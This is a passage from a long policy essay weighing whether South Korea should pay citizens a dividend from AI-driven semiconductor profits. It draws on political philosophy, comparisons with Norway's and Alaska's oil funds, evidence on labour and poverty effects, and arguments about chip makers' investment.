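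Jay Chaudhary offers another reason to treat AI differently in Capita's *The New Commons* (2025). He expects the greatest fortunes to come from AI systems that improve themselves over countless rounds, with people no longer in control, and concludes that such wealth can't justifiably belong to one person or company. He distinguishes this from the "public equity" argument, which says taxpayers deserve a stake because they funded the groundwork. But if no human effort produced the wealth, neither the company nor the public earned it. An orchard's fruit normally goes to its owner even in a year when the trees needed no tending, and Chaudhary needs to explain why software is different. He does so partly by citing public data and publicly supported infrastructure, which brings him back to the argument that society is owed for its contribution.

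### Have the companies already paid?

Samsung pays for electricity, and it pays engineers more because they are well educated. The engineers pay income tax, and Samsung pays corporate tax on its profits. On this view, Samsung has already paid for what the public contributed.

Part of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "full value". If it means what an input was worth to the company, premise 2 is true of almost every purchase, but premise 3 becomes absurd, because it would imply that a baker who turns 500 won of flour into a 3,000-won loaf owes the miller the difference. If it means the cost of supplying the input, or the price it would have fetched in a fair market, premise 2 is a much more plausible ground for a debt, but it has to be checked for each input.

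On that stricter reading, the chip makers have paid for a lot, though not everything. Since 2025, tax law has let large chip makers subtract 20% of their spending on new plant from their tax bills, so a company that spends 100 won on machinery pays 20 won less tax. Its defenders therefore can't count the full headline tax rate as repayment. In the Hynix rescue, by contrast, the creditors received shares in exchange for debt, and SK Telecom took control of the company in 2012. The banks that took the risk got something for it, even if they sold long before the AI boom. It would be odd to say that Hynix owes a second debt now because the shares turned out to be worth far more.

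Data centres are a clearer case of companies leaving costs for others to pay. Breeze in Flow's *Where Korea's AI Dividend Goes* notes that they rely on power networks, water systems and land "whose costs extend far beyond an investor's balance sheet". Charging the owner for the new substation, as Dans suggests, would address this directly and also discourage waste. A dividend paid to the whole country would do little to solve the problem for the town beside the data centre.

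The text, images and code used for training are probably the biggest input that AI developers have not fully paid for. They have made some payments. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Most people whose words ended up in training data have been paid nothing, although they may use the resulting products cheaply or for free. What developers owe particular writers and artists is a separate question from what they owe the public.

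The government doesn't need any of this to justify spending excess tax revenue, because Samsung and SK Hynix have already paid it. Kim's half-century argument may explain why citizens should benefit from that money, but citizens should benefit from all tax revenue, including what the barber pays. The argument doesn't favour a dividend over pensions, schools or repayment of the national debt, all of which also serve the people who built the industrial base. It would matter much more if Kim had proposed taking a share of the companies' after-tax profits.

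### Does an unpaid input earn a share?

Robert Nozick, the American philosopher best known for defending a minimal state, made the most influential case against such a claim. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to what they acquired justly, or received through voluntary exchange from someone who was entitled to it. The resulting distribution is fair if every step was fair, however unequal it is. On this view, a chip maker that bought its machines, hired willing workers and sold to willing customers would owe society nothing more, and Nozick would have objected even to much of the tax it already pays.

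He also attacked the idea that receiving a benefit creates a debt. If someone throws a book into your house and you read it, you may well benefit, but they can't then demand payment. You never agreed to buy the book and might have preferred to spend the money on something else. Much public support is also given without an agreement to repay it. South Korea, for example, taught its children mathematics without telling their future employers that it would later seek a share of the profit.

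The comparison works less well for subsidies, because companies lobby for those. But a government that gives money without conditions has made a gift, and it can't add conditions after the recipient becomes rich. Computer Weekly's *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment* describes the public as a shareholder in AI companies "in all but name". However, shareholders have a claim on profit because they contracted for one before they knew how the business would turn out, and the public did not. The argument for a public claim is therefore stronger for new support than for old. The government could ask for shares or a royalty in return for part of the 21.3 trillion won, and companies that disliked the terms could refuse the money.

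AI developers can't easily rely on Nozick's argument that people owe nothing for books thrown into their homes, because the developers went and took the books. He accepted that unjust acquisitions must be rectified, so if developers used people's work without a right to it, his own principles require them to make amends. Courts and legislators are arguing about whether they had that right. Nozick also borrowed from John Locke the condition that taking something out of common use must not leave others worse off. Paine had a similar standard, that civilisation should leave nobody worse off than they would have been without it. This helps explain why a libertarian introduction to *Agrarian Justice* can treat Paine's payments as compensation to people shut out of the land rather than a right to welfare.

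Many philosophers reject Nozick's starting point. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argued in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002) that nobody has a moral claim to pre-tax income as such, because income depends on laws and institutions that taxes pay for. If they are right, a government may tax excess profit without proving that the public contributed to it, as long as the whole system of property and tax is just. That would be a better foundation for a windfall tax than the contribution argument, but it depends on what a fair society looks like, so the half century of industrial effort Kim cites would hardly matter.

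### Between 5% and 90%

Even people who accept that companies owe a share disagree wildly about its size. Sanders has introduced a bill that would give the American government half of the leading AI companies, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. His figure sits among others that rest on much the same reasoning:

| | Society's share | Share of what |
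|---|---|---|
| Paine | 10%, or more without direct heirs | Property passing at death |
| Simon | About 90% in principle, 70% in practice | Income |
| Sanders | 50% | Ownership of leading AI companies |
| Offer that Dans dismisses | 5% | Not specified |

The numbers measure different things, so they can't be ranked directly, but none follows from the argument. Paine said only that a tenth was "perhaps" fair, and Simon called his own estimate rough.

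Dividing credit for jointly produced wealth is difficult because the parties' claims can add up to more than the total. Suppose a company and the public together produce 100 won, and neither could produce anything alone. Without either one, the whole 100 won would disappear, so each can claim credit for all of it, and the two claims add up to 200 won.

Game theorists often divide joint gains with the Shapley value, which considers every order in which the contributors could join and gives each one the average amount it adds on arrival. Here that means 50 won each. But if we count schools, the power grid and state research as three contributors, all of them indispensable, each of the four parties gets 25 won. The public's share rises from 50 to 75 won, although what everyone contributed is the same. If we instead split the company into engineers, managers and investors, its share rises. The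 formula is precise, but someone must first decide whom to count as a separate contributor.

Society may be owed something even if nobody can calculate the exact amount. Courts put a sum on injuries and lost reputations, and legislatures choose tax rates without proof that 25% is correct. For training data, Vincent proposes a "presumptive commons-rent tax" that developers could avoid by showing which data their models' abilities come from. The state would presume that a model depends on common data and tax the developer accordingly, which would give the company a reason to keep records and disclose them. This could produce a usable tax, but legislators would still have to choose the rate. The approach also offers little for memory chips, because nobody can trace an HBM chip's profit back to a school in Daegu.

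Kim's essay gave no percentage either. The Asia Business Daily's editorial on the debate that followed, *In the Age of AI, Who Owns the 'Excess'?*, concedes in a heading that nobody has an answer for how to share the profits.

### Why everyone, and why only Koreans?

Even if the public has a claim of a definite size, paying everyone the same amount is not an obvious way to settle it. A retired chip engineer contributed more than a student who moved to Seoul last year, and villagers living beside a transmission line bear more of the burden than people living in Gangnam.

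Paine wanted to pay rich and poor alike, partly "to prevent invidious distinctions". Equal payments also have practical advantages, since nobody has to prove what they contributed and the state needs no large bureaucracy to check. Chaudhary prefers cash to public services for similar reasons: people can decide for themselves what they need, and cash can reach them faster than a new programme. These administrative points are sensible, but they apply whether or not anybody owes the money.

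The state could also repay people in kind. Under the AI for All programme, due for a full launch in December 2026, groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are to give everyone in South Korea free and unlimited use of general AI services. Han (2026), in *Can AI be a public utility?*, reports that the government is providing up to 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors this year and plans to cover the operating costs from 2027. The government is therefore paying for what looks like a return on the public's contribution. The participating companies get processors, money for running costs and users across the country, so the programme is another public input for which someone may later want repayment.

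A single country's claim to a share of AI wealth is harder to justify against AI developers than against chip makers. Korean schools, power stations and research institutes helped Samsung and SK Hynix a great deal, although both companies also depend on foreign machinery and customers. AI training data, however, comes from around the world. *The AI Dividend* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2023) proposed charging big technology companies for using people's data and paying the money to Americans. A blog post with the same title objected that on the internet "the public is global", so people outside the United States had the same grievance but would get nothing.

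If writing the text that trains AI gives people a claim to the wealth it creates, a novelist in Nairobi whose books trained an American model has as strong a claim as one in Boston. Koreans would also have a claim against AI companies that pay most of their taxes elsewhere. A Korean dividend from chip revenue wouldn't satisfy that claim, because the money comes from a different industry.

A defender of national dividends can answer that only states have the power to tax and the means to pay every resident, and that paying some contributors is better than paying none. This is reasonable as a first step, but it leaves the other contributors unpaid. Addis Fortune published a proposal for an International AI Dividend Fund to protect countries that have no leading AI companies. The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026) reports that South Korea's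 finance minister promised in October to help build a global "AI basic society" that leaves no country behind. The proposed fund comes closer than a national dividend to what the contribution argument requires, but no government with a large AI industry has an obvious reason to pay into it.

### Catherine Thorbecke's case for buying peace

Two days after the market fell, the Bloomberg Opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke defended the proposal on different grounds. In *AI Backlash Will Cost More Than a Dividend*, Thorbecke (2026) argued that if AI brings both the abundance and the job losses that its makers predict, a dividend would "look cheap" beside the populist backlash. In the Taipei Times version, she calls it a possible "price of keeping capitalism alive". She also mentions the contribution argument, that AI developers built their systems from the data and creativity of billions of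 people. But her main argument is about avoiding a backlash, so it would hold even if the developers had paid for all of that material.

It is an argument for insurance. A dividend is worth buying if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the chance of a damaging backlash without the dividend, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the loss such a backlash would cause, and C is what the dividend costs. Suppose a backlash would cost the country 200 trillion won and the dividend would cut the chance of one from 20% to 10%. The expected saving is 20 trillion won, so a dividend costing 15 trillion is a bargain and one costing 30 trillion is not. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The hardest to find is the difference between p₀ and p₁. People who fear for their careers or dislike the data centre at the end of the road may stay angry after a payment arrives, and a payment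 that looks like a bribe could make them angrier.

Judging by Thorbecke's figures, South Korea seems to need this insurance less than the United States does. In a Pew Research Center survey, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Among Americans the share was half, up from 37% in 2021, and the United States has already had protests against data centres and some violence. Thorbecke thinks South Korea matters because even in a country so fond of technology, people know that the gains from growth are not shared evenly. Public opinion can turn quickly, and it is easier to insure against a backlash before it starts, but the 16% figure does not suggest that South Korea needs a dividend to prevent an uprising.

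*What Will Happen When the A.I. Barons Give Back?* (Wallace-Wells, 2026) describes proposals that AI billionaires floated as they began to reckon with the backlash, including a basic income paid in computing power. *The Intelligence Dividend* (Valenti, 2026) quotes Neil Rimer, a venture capitalist who has invested in Anthropic, as saying that redistribution would be "either voluntary or it'll be involuntary".

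None of this makes the money a debt. A shopkeeper who pays a gang not to break the shop's windows may be prudent, but the gang has no right to the money. A company can also owe a debt that it could safely ignore. The novelist in Nairobi, for example, may have one of the strongest claims on an AI developer despite having almost no power to threaten it.

The two grounds also lead to different payments. A debt should reflect what people contributed or lost, and it remains due even if they are patient. Insurance should go where it prevents the most trouble, cost no more than necessary, and stop when the danger passes. Thorbecke's suggestions are closer to insurance. She doubts that mailing cheques to everybody is enough, since it could raise inflation and reduce citizens to consumers. She wants companies that use AI to justify layoffs to disclose where the cuts fall, so that governments can direct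 relief to the workers and regions hit first, and she suggests that excess tax revenue could pay for some of that relief.

Paine appealed to both justice and self-interest, but put justice first. He thought it useful to show that his plan served people's interests, and told property owners that a national fund would make their wealth safer at a time when the poor were losing their awe of the rich. But he insisted that in a plan founded on justice, interest "ought not to be admitted into the calculation". Dans's objection to the 5% tip shows why this order matters. If a company owes 20% but offers 5% because that is enough to calm the public, it still owes 15%.

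## Are AI profits like oil revenue?

In Norway and Alaska, the state owned the oil before any company pumped it, so neither had to work out how much the public had contributed to an oil company's success. This makes the oil comparison attractive to defenders of a national dividend, and Kim cited Norway. The comparison works well as advice on handling a large, unstable income, but it is much weaker as an argument that citizens own part of the chip makers' profit.

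### Where rent comes from

Suppose the world needs oil from three fields. Each field's costs include the return investors require, so a field that just covers its costs stays open.

| Field | Cost per barrel | Rent at $70 a barrel | Rent at $50 a barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | $50 | $30 |
| B | $45 | $25 | $5 |
| C | $70 | $0 | Field closes |

At $70, field C just breaks even. The owner of field A gets the same price and keeps $50 of economic rent because the oil there is closer to the surface, an advantage the owner did nothing to create. If the price falls to $50, field C closes, but field A keeps pumping and earns a smaller rent.

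David Ricardo explained farm rents in this way in 1817. Land and oil are simple cases because nobody can make more of them. If memory chips earn more than investors need, somebody can usually build another plant, and the extra supply lowers the price. But a plant takes years to build, and until it opens, the owners of existing plants earn something that looks just like rent, which the economist Alfred Marshall called quasi-rent.

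### How Norway collects oil money and spends it

Oil companies in Norway pay the ordinary company tax of 22% and a special tax of 71.8%, according to *The petroleum tax system* on the government information site Norwegian Petroleum. The combined rate is 78%, rather than the sum of the two, because companies deduct the first tax before they calculate the second. On 100 kroner of profit, a company pays 22 in company tax and 71.8% of the remaining 78, or about 56, in special tax, which leaves it with 22.

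Norway makes that tax rate workable by sharing companies' costs. Few would drill if the state taxed only their successes. For the special tax, a company deducts an investment in full in the year it makes it, rather than over six years as for ordinary company tax. If it has no income to deduct the investment from, the state pays it the special-tax value of the loss the following year. Over the life of a project, the state takes 56% of the income through the special tax and bears 56% of the costs, much like a silent partner with a 56% stake. This is meant to ensure that a project worth doing before tax is still worth doing after it. Officials can also set "norm prices" for petroleum, so that a company can't shrink its taxable profit by selling cheaply to a sister company.

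The state also directly owns about 30% of the country's oil and gas reserves, through a portfolio that the state company Petoro manages. The portfolio brought in 243 billion kroner net in 2025, according to OE Digital's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b*. This was more than a third of the state's net cash flow from petroleum that year.

Norway puts the state's net petroleum income into the Government Pension Fund Global, a sovereign wealth fund it set up in 1990. The fund began 2026 with about 21.3 trillion kroner, or 3.8 million kroner (more than $400,000) for every resident. The government uses the fund to cover the gap between its spending and its non-petroleum revenue, and residents receive no direct payments from it. In the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026), 686 billion kroner of petroleum money goes into the fund in 2026 and 466 billion comes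 out to balance the budget.

A fiscal rule from 2001 limits spending from the fund to about 3% of its value a year over time, which is roughly its expected long-run return after inflation, according to the IMF. The rule applies to a "structural" amount, which leaves out the effects of booms and recessions. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports that this amount was 579 billion kroner for 2026, or 2.7% of the fund, and that the government has proposed 2.7% again for 2027. The money reaches Norwegians through hospitals, schools and lower taxes. By the structural measure, it covered 26.8% of government spending in the original 2026 budget proposal, according to the Norwegian government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*.

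The Iran war pushed up energy prices in 2026. The Norwegian state's expected petroleum revenue rose from $60.7 billion to $78.7 billion, according to AOG Digital's *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* (2026), and the government said the extra money should go into the fund. At 3%, the extra $18 billion allows about $0.5 billion more spending a year. Because spending depends on how much Norway has saved, the finance minister doesn't have to guess whether oil will stay expensive. Kim's excess tax revenue, by contrast, depends on how wrong the budget forecast was.

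### Alaska's annual payments

Alaska pays its residents a dividend funded by oil revenue. In the 1970s, North Slope oil brought the state a windfall of nearly $900 million, which legislators quickly spent, as Jones and Marinescu (2022) recount in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*. Voters responded in 1976 by creating the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. Companies pay these royalties because the state owns the oil. Governor Jay Hammond later wanted residents to have a personal interest in protecting the fund, and the state paid the first dividend, of $1,000, in 1982.

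Alaska pays its dividend from the income of a fund that invests in shares, bonds and property, not from the current year's oil money. Oil has supplied only 2–3% of the fund's annual growth since 1985, according to *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer, 2023). Under the formula in state law, officials add up the fund's realised income over five years, take 21% of the total, halve it and divide the result among everyone eligible. If the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years, the pot would be $2.1 billion, or $3,500 each for 600,000 people. Adults and children receive the same amount once they have lived in Alaska for a year, with a few exceptions, such as people in prison for a felony.

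The state followed the formula until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of the money for the dividend after oil revenue collapsed. The veto cut the payment from an estimated $2,052 to $1,022 (Anchorage Daily News, *Gov. Walker's veto cuts Alaska Permanent Fund dividends to $1,022*, 2016). The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that spending the fund's income is subject to the normal budget process, including the governor's veto. The formula is still in the statute, but legislators don't have to follow it.

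In 2018, Alaska's lawmakers limited how much the state may take from the Permanent Fund each year. Since July 2021, the limit has been 5% of the fund's average value over five years, according to Petroleum News. A larger dividend leaves less of that money for public services. In 2021, a senator complained in the Alaska Senate's *Protecting the Permanent Fund and Following the Law* that the governor wanted to exceed the limit to pay a larger dividend.

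Payments have varied widely. The table draws on Jones and Marinescu for 2015; Fortune (2022); the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024); the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025); and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

| Year | Payment per person | Basis |
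|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Formula amount, cut by veto |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $2,622 dividend plus $662 for energy costs |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Dividend plus energy rebate |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Dividend set by legislature |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $1,000 dividend plus $200 for energy costs |

Alaska's $1,000 dividend in 2025 was its lowest ever after inflation, and legislators kept the same base amount in 2026. The extra $200 paid in 2026 came from a wartime rise in oil prices, while Norway chose to save its revenue from the same rise, according to *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026). Since 2020, Alaska's legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

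The fund was worth $86.3 billion in early 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). It pays for 50–60% of state operations in an ordinary year, the Juneau Independent reports, so the dividend is an obvious target for cuts when the state is short of money. Walker proposed ending it with a final payment of $10,000, according to Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins plans a constitutional amendment on the fund, and Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, argues that it should also protect the dividend. Alaska has no state income tax, so much of the argument is over who pays for public services, since a dividend cut takes the same amount from every recipient, whatever their income.

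Kim wanted South Korea to agree on principles before the money arrived. Alaska did that and put a formula into law, but the state stopped following it when it ran badly short of money.

### What the payments did to work and poverty

Nearly everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so researchers can't simply compare people who receive it with people who don't. Jones and Marinescu instead built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, that matched Alaska's employment and population from 1977 to 1981. They compared it with the real Alaska from 1982 to 2014. The share of people with jobs was 0.1 percentage points higher in the real Alaska, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to +3.3 points. Part-time work was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17%, and its confidence interval excluded zero.

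These results make a mass withdrawal from work very unlikely, but they do not rule out a moderate one. Using research on lottery winners, Jones and Marinescu calculated that the extra income by itself should have lowered employment by about 1.7 points, well within their interval. They think people spent their dividends locally and created jobs that made up for the loss. Their evidence is indirect: employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere.

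Another difficulty, Bibler and colleagues note, is that Alaska's job market was changing for other reasons just before the first dividend. Workers had finished the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in 1977, and the state abolished its income tax in 1980. To avoid this problem, they compared the months after each payment in years with large and small dividends, from 1994 to 2017. An extra $1,000 per person led employed women to work 1.25 fewer hours a week in those months, while men became 1.7 percentage points more likely to have a job. Overall, the labour market shrank by about 0.8% on an annual basis. The method would miss slow changes, such as people retiring earlier because they expect a payment every year.

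The evidence on poverty is clearer. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, used census records since 1990 and corrected them for dividends paid to children, which official statistics often miss. The dividend reduced the number of Alaskans below the US poverty line by 20–40%. Poverty among rural Indigenous Alaskans fell from 28% to under 22%. Excluding the unusual year of 2020, up to 15% of children would have been poor without the dividend, instead of 10%. The effect has weakened since 2000 because payments haven't kept up with inflation.

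Berman measured the direct effect of the cash, so the estimates don't show whether the same money would have helped poor families more if spent on schools or healthcare. The employment studies covered payments too small to live on, so they are a reasonable guide to a modest national dividend but a poor one to a full universal basic income.

### Oil fields and chip plants

The comparison is weakest on ownership. An oil royalty is a price charged by the owner of the oil, and South Korea has no equivalent to sell to Samsung. The company pays for the machines, designs and staff it uses to make its chips.

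But what counts as common property is partly a political decision, as Norway's own history shows. Trygve Slagsvold Vedum (2024), then Norway's finance minister, recounts in the speech *Financing change* that private investors bought up waterfalls in the 19th century, and that in 1906 foreigners owned three quarters of those developed for industry. Opponents of national control warned that it would scare away capital, but they lost. Norway has since extended the same principle to fish farms and onshore wind power, which now pay a resource rent tax. Still, each of these industries needs a particular river, fjord or hillside that the state can refuse permission to use, and it is hard to name anything similar that a memory chip maker uses.

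An oil company that leaves Norway to avoid its taxes can't take the oil with it. A chip maker can't easily move a finished plant either, but it can build the next one abroad. Samsung and SK Hynix already make memory chips in China.

Companies spend heavily to find and extract oil, which is why Norway lets them deduct the cost. But the oil already exists, whereas HBM chips have to be manufactured. However, memory prices soared largely because other companies decided to build AI data centres, so the memory makers did not create the shortage by themselves.

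Oil also runs out, so Norway invests the proceeds in shares and bonds that later generations can live on. Chip profits don't deplete a national resource, so this reason for saving doesn't apply to them. But they could disappear long before an oil field would run dry, which is a separate reason to save.

Memory prices swing far more than oil prices. Norway's finance ministry recorded an average oil price of $68 a barrel for 2025 and forecast $91 for 2026 and $80 for 2027. The contract price of a standard 8-gigabit DRAM chip fell from over $8 in autumn 2018 to under $3 a year later, rose to about $4 in 2021 and fell to roughly $1.30 in 2023.

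### Scarcity, risk or the top of a cycle?

Memory prices fall far in a slump because a plant, once built, can make more chips cheaply, so its owner keeps producing even when the price no longer covers the cost of building it. In 2023 SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, and Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion.

These losses support the view that high profits are a reward for earlier risk. Suppose investors put 100 won into a plant and have an even chance of getting back 180 won in a boom or 40 won in a slump. The average is 110 won, a return of 10%, and we can assume they wouldn't have invested for less. None of their 80 won profit after a boom is excess profit, even if it looks excessive, because they needed the chance of gaining 80 to accept the chance of losing 60. Some investors in this industry did lose everything when the German memory maker Qimonda became insolvent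 in 2009 and Japan's Elpida did in 2012.

Risk probably does not explain all of the profits of 2026. SK Hynix earned about 181 trillion won in the first nine months. Suppose its investors needed a pre-tax return of 20% a year on 200 trillion won of capital, or 40 trillion won a year (both the rate and the capital are invented for illustration). If the company made money in only one year out of four, it would have to earn 160 trillion won in that year, and it earned more than that in nine months. If it made money in only one year out of ten, it would need 400 trillion won, and even the 2026 profits might only compensate investors for their risk. However, SK Hynix has made an operating profit in every year since 2013 except 2023, so one good year in four is already a pessimistic assumption.

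Much of the profit is therefore probably rent from scarcity. This can be true even if the industry is near the top of a cycle, because a shortage produces rent for as long as it lasts.

SK Hynix's forecast of a shortage through 2030 is more plausible for the first two years than for the last two, because most plants started in 2026 won't produce much before 2028. By 2029 those plants should be open, and China's CXMT should have added capacity too. Industry analysts also talked of a "supercycle" in 2017 and 2018, when cloud companies were filling their data centres with memory. Shortly afterwards, the price of memory fell from over $8 to under $3.

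Investors seem doubtful too. Although the two chip makers' profits have doubled since Kim wrote his essay, the KOSPI in early December was almost 30% below its level before the essay. Interest rates and the mood about AI also affect share prices, but a fall this large doesn't suggest that investors are very confident record profits will continue year after year.

A dividend paid directly from chip-tax revenue would be generous in 2026 but might have no funding after a year like 2023. Alaska's former formula avoided this problem by basing payments on investment income averaged over five years. South Korea could copy it only by first saving a large part of the revenue from the boom, which would leave little to pay out during the boom.

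### Henry George and the land under the plants

Rent can also come from what people build. The American economist Henry George, who wrote *Progress and Poverty* (1879), saw land prices soar in San Francisco before the first transcontinental railway was complete. The landowners hadn't built the railway, so George argued that the increase in value belonged to everyone. He wanted a single tax on land rent to replace all other taxes.

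Vedum updated the argument in a *Financial Times* article, *Tax lessons for governments from Henry George* (2025). He wrote that companies without a single location can also make "super-profits" from user data, patents, market power and worldwide supply chains. He argued that some of that profit should go to the states that provide the infrastructure these companies need. He accepted that George's single tax would not reach companies whose assets can move, so he proposed international tax cooperation, building on the 15% minimum tax that more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted.

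This is a good argument that oil and land aren't the only sources of rent. Other people's investment in AI data centres made existing memory plants more valuable, roughly as the railway did for land beside the tracks. But the memory makers have a better defence than the landowners had. SK Hynix developed its first HBM in 2013, nearly a decade before ChatGPT, and spent years on a product with few buyers.

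In his 2024 speech, Vedum went further and asked whether human data should count as a jointly owned natural resource, with digital platforms and large AI models as "digital railroads". His argument applies more to AI developers than to chip makers. Unlike oil, data isn't used up, so any number of companies can train a model on the same book. If they all have access to it, competition should push their profits down. Any lasting rent has to come from something rivals can't copy, such as a platform's hold over its users or access to scarce computing power.

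The Henry George School of Social Science has published a proposal for South Korea that stays closer to George's ideas. In *What Would Henry George Say?*, Dziedzicki (2026) thinks an AI dividend would help with inequality but also wants a land value tax, especially on land under factories that make equipment for AI. He thinks the tax would return value that society created and could help offset job losses and a warming climate.

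A land value tax applies to the site but not the buildings, so expanding a plant on the same site doesn't increase the tax, and the land can't be moved abroad. But the tax would raise very little from chip makers, because their profit comes from what is inside the buildings and the price of industrial land hardly reflects it. Samsung's complex at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, covers about 2.9 million square metres. At an assumed 2 million won per square metre, the land would be worth 5.8 trillion won. A tax of 5% a year would bring in 0.29 trillion won, less than 0.3% of Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter alone.

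The tax could do more in the towns around the plants, where homes and shops gain value when thousands of well-paid engineers arrive. Kim counted property owners in and around Seoul among the main winners from the boom. George's argument applies to them almost unchanged, and the state could tax their gains without first deciding how much of Samsung's profit is rent.

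## Would a dividend reduce investment and competitiveness?

Paying citizens from tax that Samsung and SK Hynix already owe would not change the return on a new chip plant. A new tax on their profits could make some plants not worth building, although a tax that shares losses as well as gains discourages far less investment than one that only takes from successful projects. Most critics warned about a new tax or profit-sharing. Their best argument against a dividend paid from existing taxes is that it might lead to one of these.

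### The case for leaving profits alone

Lee Byung-tae, an emeritus professor at the science university KAIST, called the dividend the product of a feudal view of the company and said it infringed on the market and shareholders' rights (박, 2026, *이병태 "국민배당은 봉건적 기업관 산물…시장·주주권 침해"*). He is also a vice-chair of President Lee's own committee on regulatory reform.

Many other critics were responding to the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon. Reuters' *Exclusive-South Korea labour minister calls on tech firms to share excess AI* (2026) reports that he wanted companies that beat their profit targets to consider sharing the gains, after tax, with suppliers and workers. Unlike Kim Yong-beom's dividend, his proposal would use the companies' own money, but the economic objections apply to any claim on chip profits.

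The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, replied that reinvestment had to come first. In a post quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Industry Minister on Debate Over 'Redistribution' of Conglomerate Excess Profits*, he wrote that rival countries were investing on a huge scale and that a single missed opportunity could put Korean firms on a path to irreversible defeat. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, said that profits should pay for investment, hiring and research, according to Financial News' *KEF Pushes Back Against Bonus Controversy* (2026). Jung (2026) reports in *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them?* that Yoon Dong-yeol, a business professor at Konkuk University, pointed to the industry's booms and busts and wanted the country to invest in people, skills and industry rather than divide up one year's surplus.

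Lee Woo-young, who used to run the state's training agency, said that further claims on profits would be double taxation and warned that they could make companies less willing to invest. He also asks who would be responsible for "excess losses" (Kim, 2026, *'If we share excess profits, do we share excess losses too?'*). Peter Howitt, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2025, made a milder case at a press briefing in Seoul. He said that the state was already taxing the profits and advised the country to "wait and see" before adding anything (Choi, 2026, *Nobel economist Howitt urges Korea to 'wait and see'*).

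Another worry is that investors will take the debate itself as a hint of future policy. In Herald Business' *Ministers diverge on what to do with semiconductor boom earnings*, an official at an economic ministry said this is bound to happen once ministers start promoting such a debate. Homin Lee, the Lombard Odier strategist who blamed Kim's essay for the share-price fall in May, assumed that investors had read the essay this way.

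Foreign competitors of South Korea's chipmakers get public money. The United States awarded Micron about $6.2 billion in grants, and China set up a 344-billion-yuan state fund for its chip industry in 2024. But the United States also awarded up to $4.7 billion to Samsung for plants in Texas and $458 million to SK Hynix for a plant in Indiana.

Memory makers also have good reason to keep cash for bad years. The operating profit of Samsung's chip division fell from nearly 10 trillion won in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.27 trillion in the fourth, the lowest since 2009 according to UNIST, a science university in Ulsan. In February 2023, Samsung Electronics borrowed 20 trillion won from its display subsidiary to keep investing. SK Hynix cut its investment by more than half that year. Koh (2026), an economist at the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, describes the industry's investment cycles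 as large and procyclical, meaning companies build most when business is good.

It is now much harder to argue that the companies are short of cash. *As debate over excess profit distribution spreads* (2026), a Financial News editorial, warns that bonuses, corporate tax and further redistribution could leave almost nothing to invest. But SK Hynix plans to return 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026, money it has decided not to put into plants. A levy could still do harm by lowering the returns shareholders expect, since they finance plants in the hope of such payouts.

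More investment is also not always better. Lin Weizhi, a former strategy executive at the Taiwanese electronics maker Foxconn, warns that Korea could fall into a "Capex Trap" (Financial News, 2026). If AI demand slows around 2032, the new plants may lose customers before they have paid for themselves.

### Three policies that critics often treat as one

A dividend paid from tax revenue already collected does not change a chip maker's costs, sales or tax bill. It can affect investment only indirectly, by changing what investors expect or by using money that would otherwise have paid for something chip makers need.

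The second effect could be considerable. Chip plants need a lot of power and water, and the industry minister has promised to supply both on time. According to IANS's *South Korea Urged to Invest Aggressively in AI Infrastructure for Future Growth* (2026), Kim Yong-beom himself says the capital region has no spare land, electricity or water. A dividend that delayed a power line to a new cluster of plants would delay the plants too, but chip makers would lose nothing if the dividend replaced a less useful project. In July the government chose to put extra chip revenue into a fund for big industrial projects and young people, according to Connor's *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom* (2026).

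A permanent tax on rent would take part of whatever a plant earns beyond the return investors require. It should not deter investors from building a worthwhile plant if the state measures that return correctly and treats losses fairly. The Korea Economic Research Institute, which Herald Business cites, considers excess profit extremely difficult to measure in practice, and an unnamed industry official asked Jung who would decide what is normal.

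A surprise windfall tax can raise money from plants that companies have already built without undoing those investments. But it discourages investment in later plants if investors expect them to be taxed the same way.

### One plant, four tax rules

Suppose a plant costs 100 won to build. A year later it returns 180 won if memory prices are high and 60 won if they are low, with equal chances. Investors require a return of 10%. The plant's net present value (NPV) is what it is expected to return, in today's money, minus what it costs:

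NPV = (½ × 180 + ½ × 60) ÷ 1.10 − 100 = +9.1

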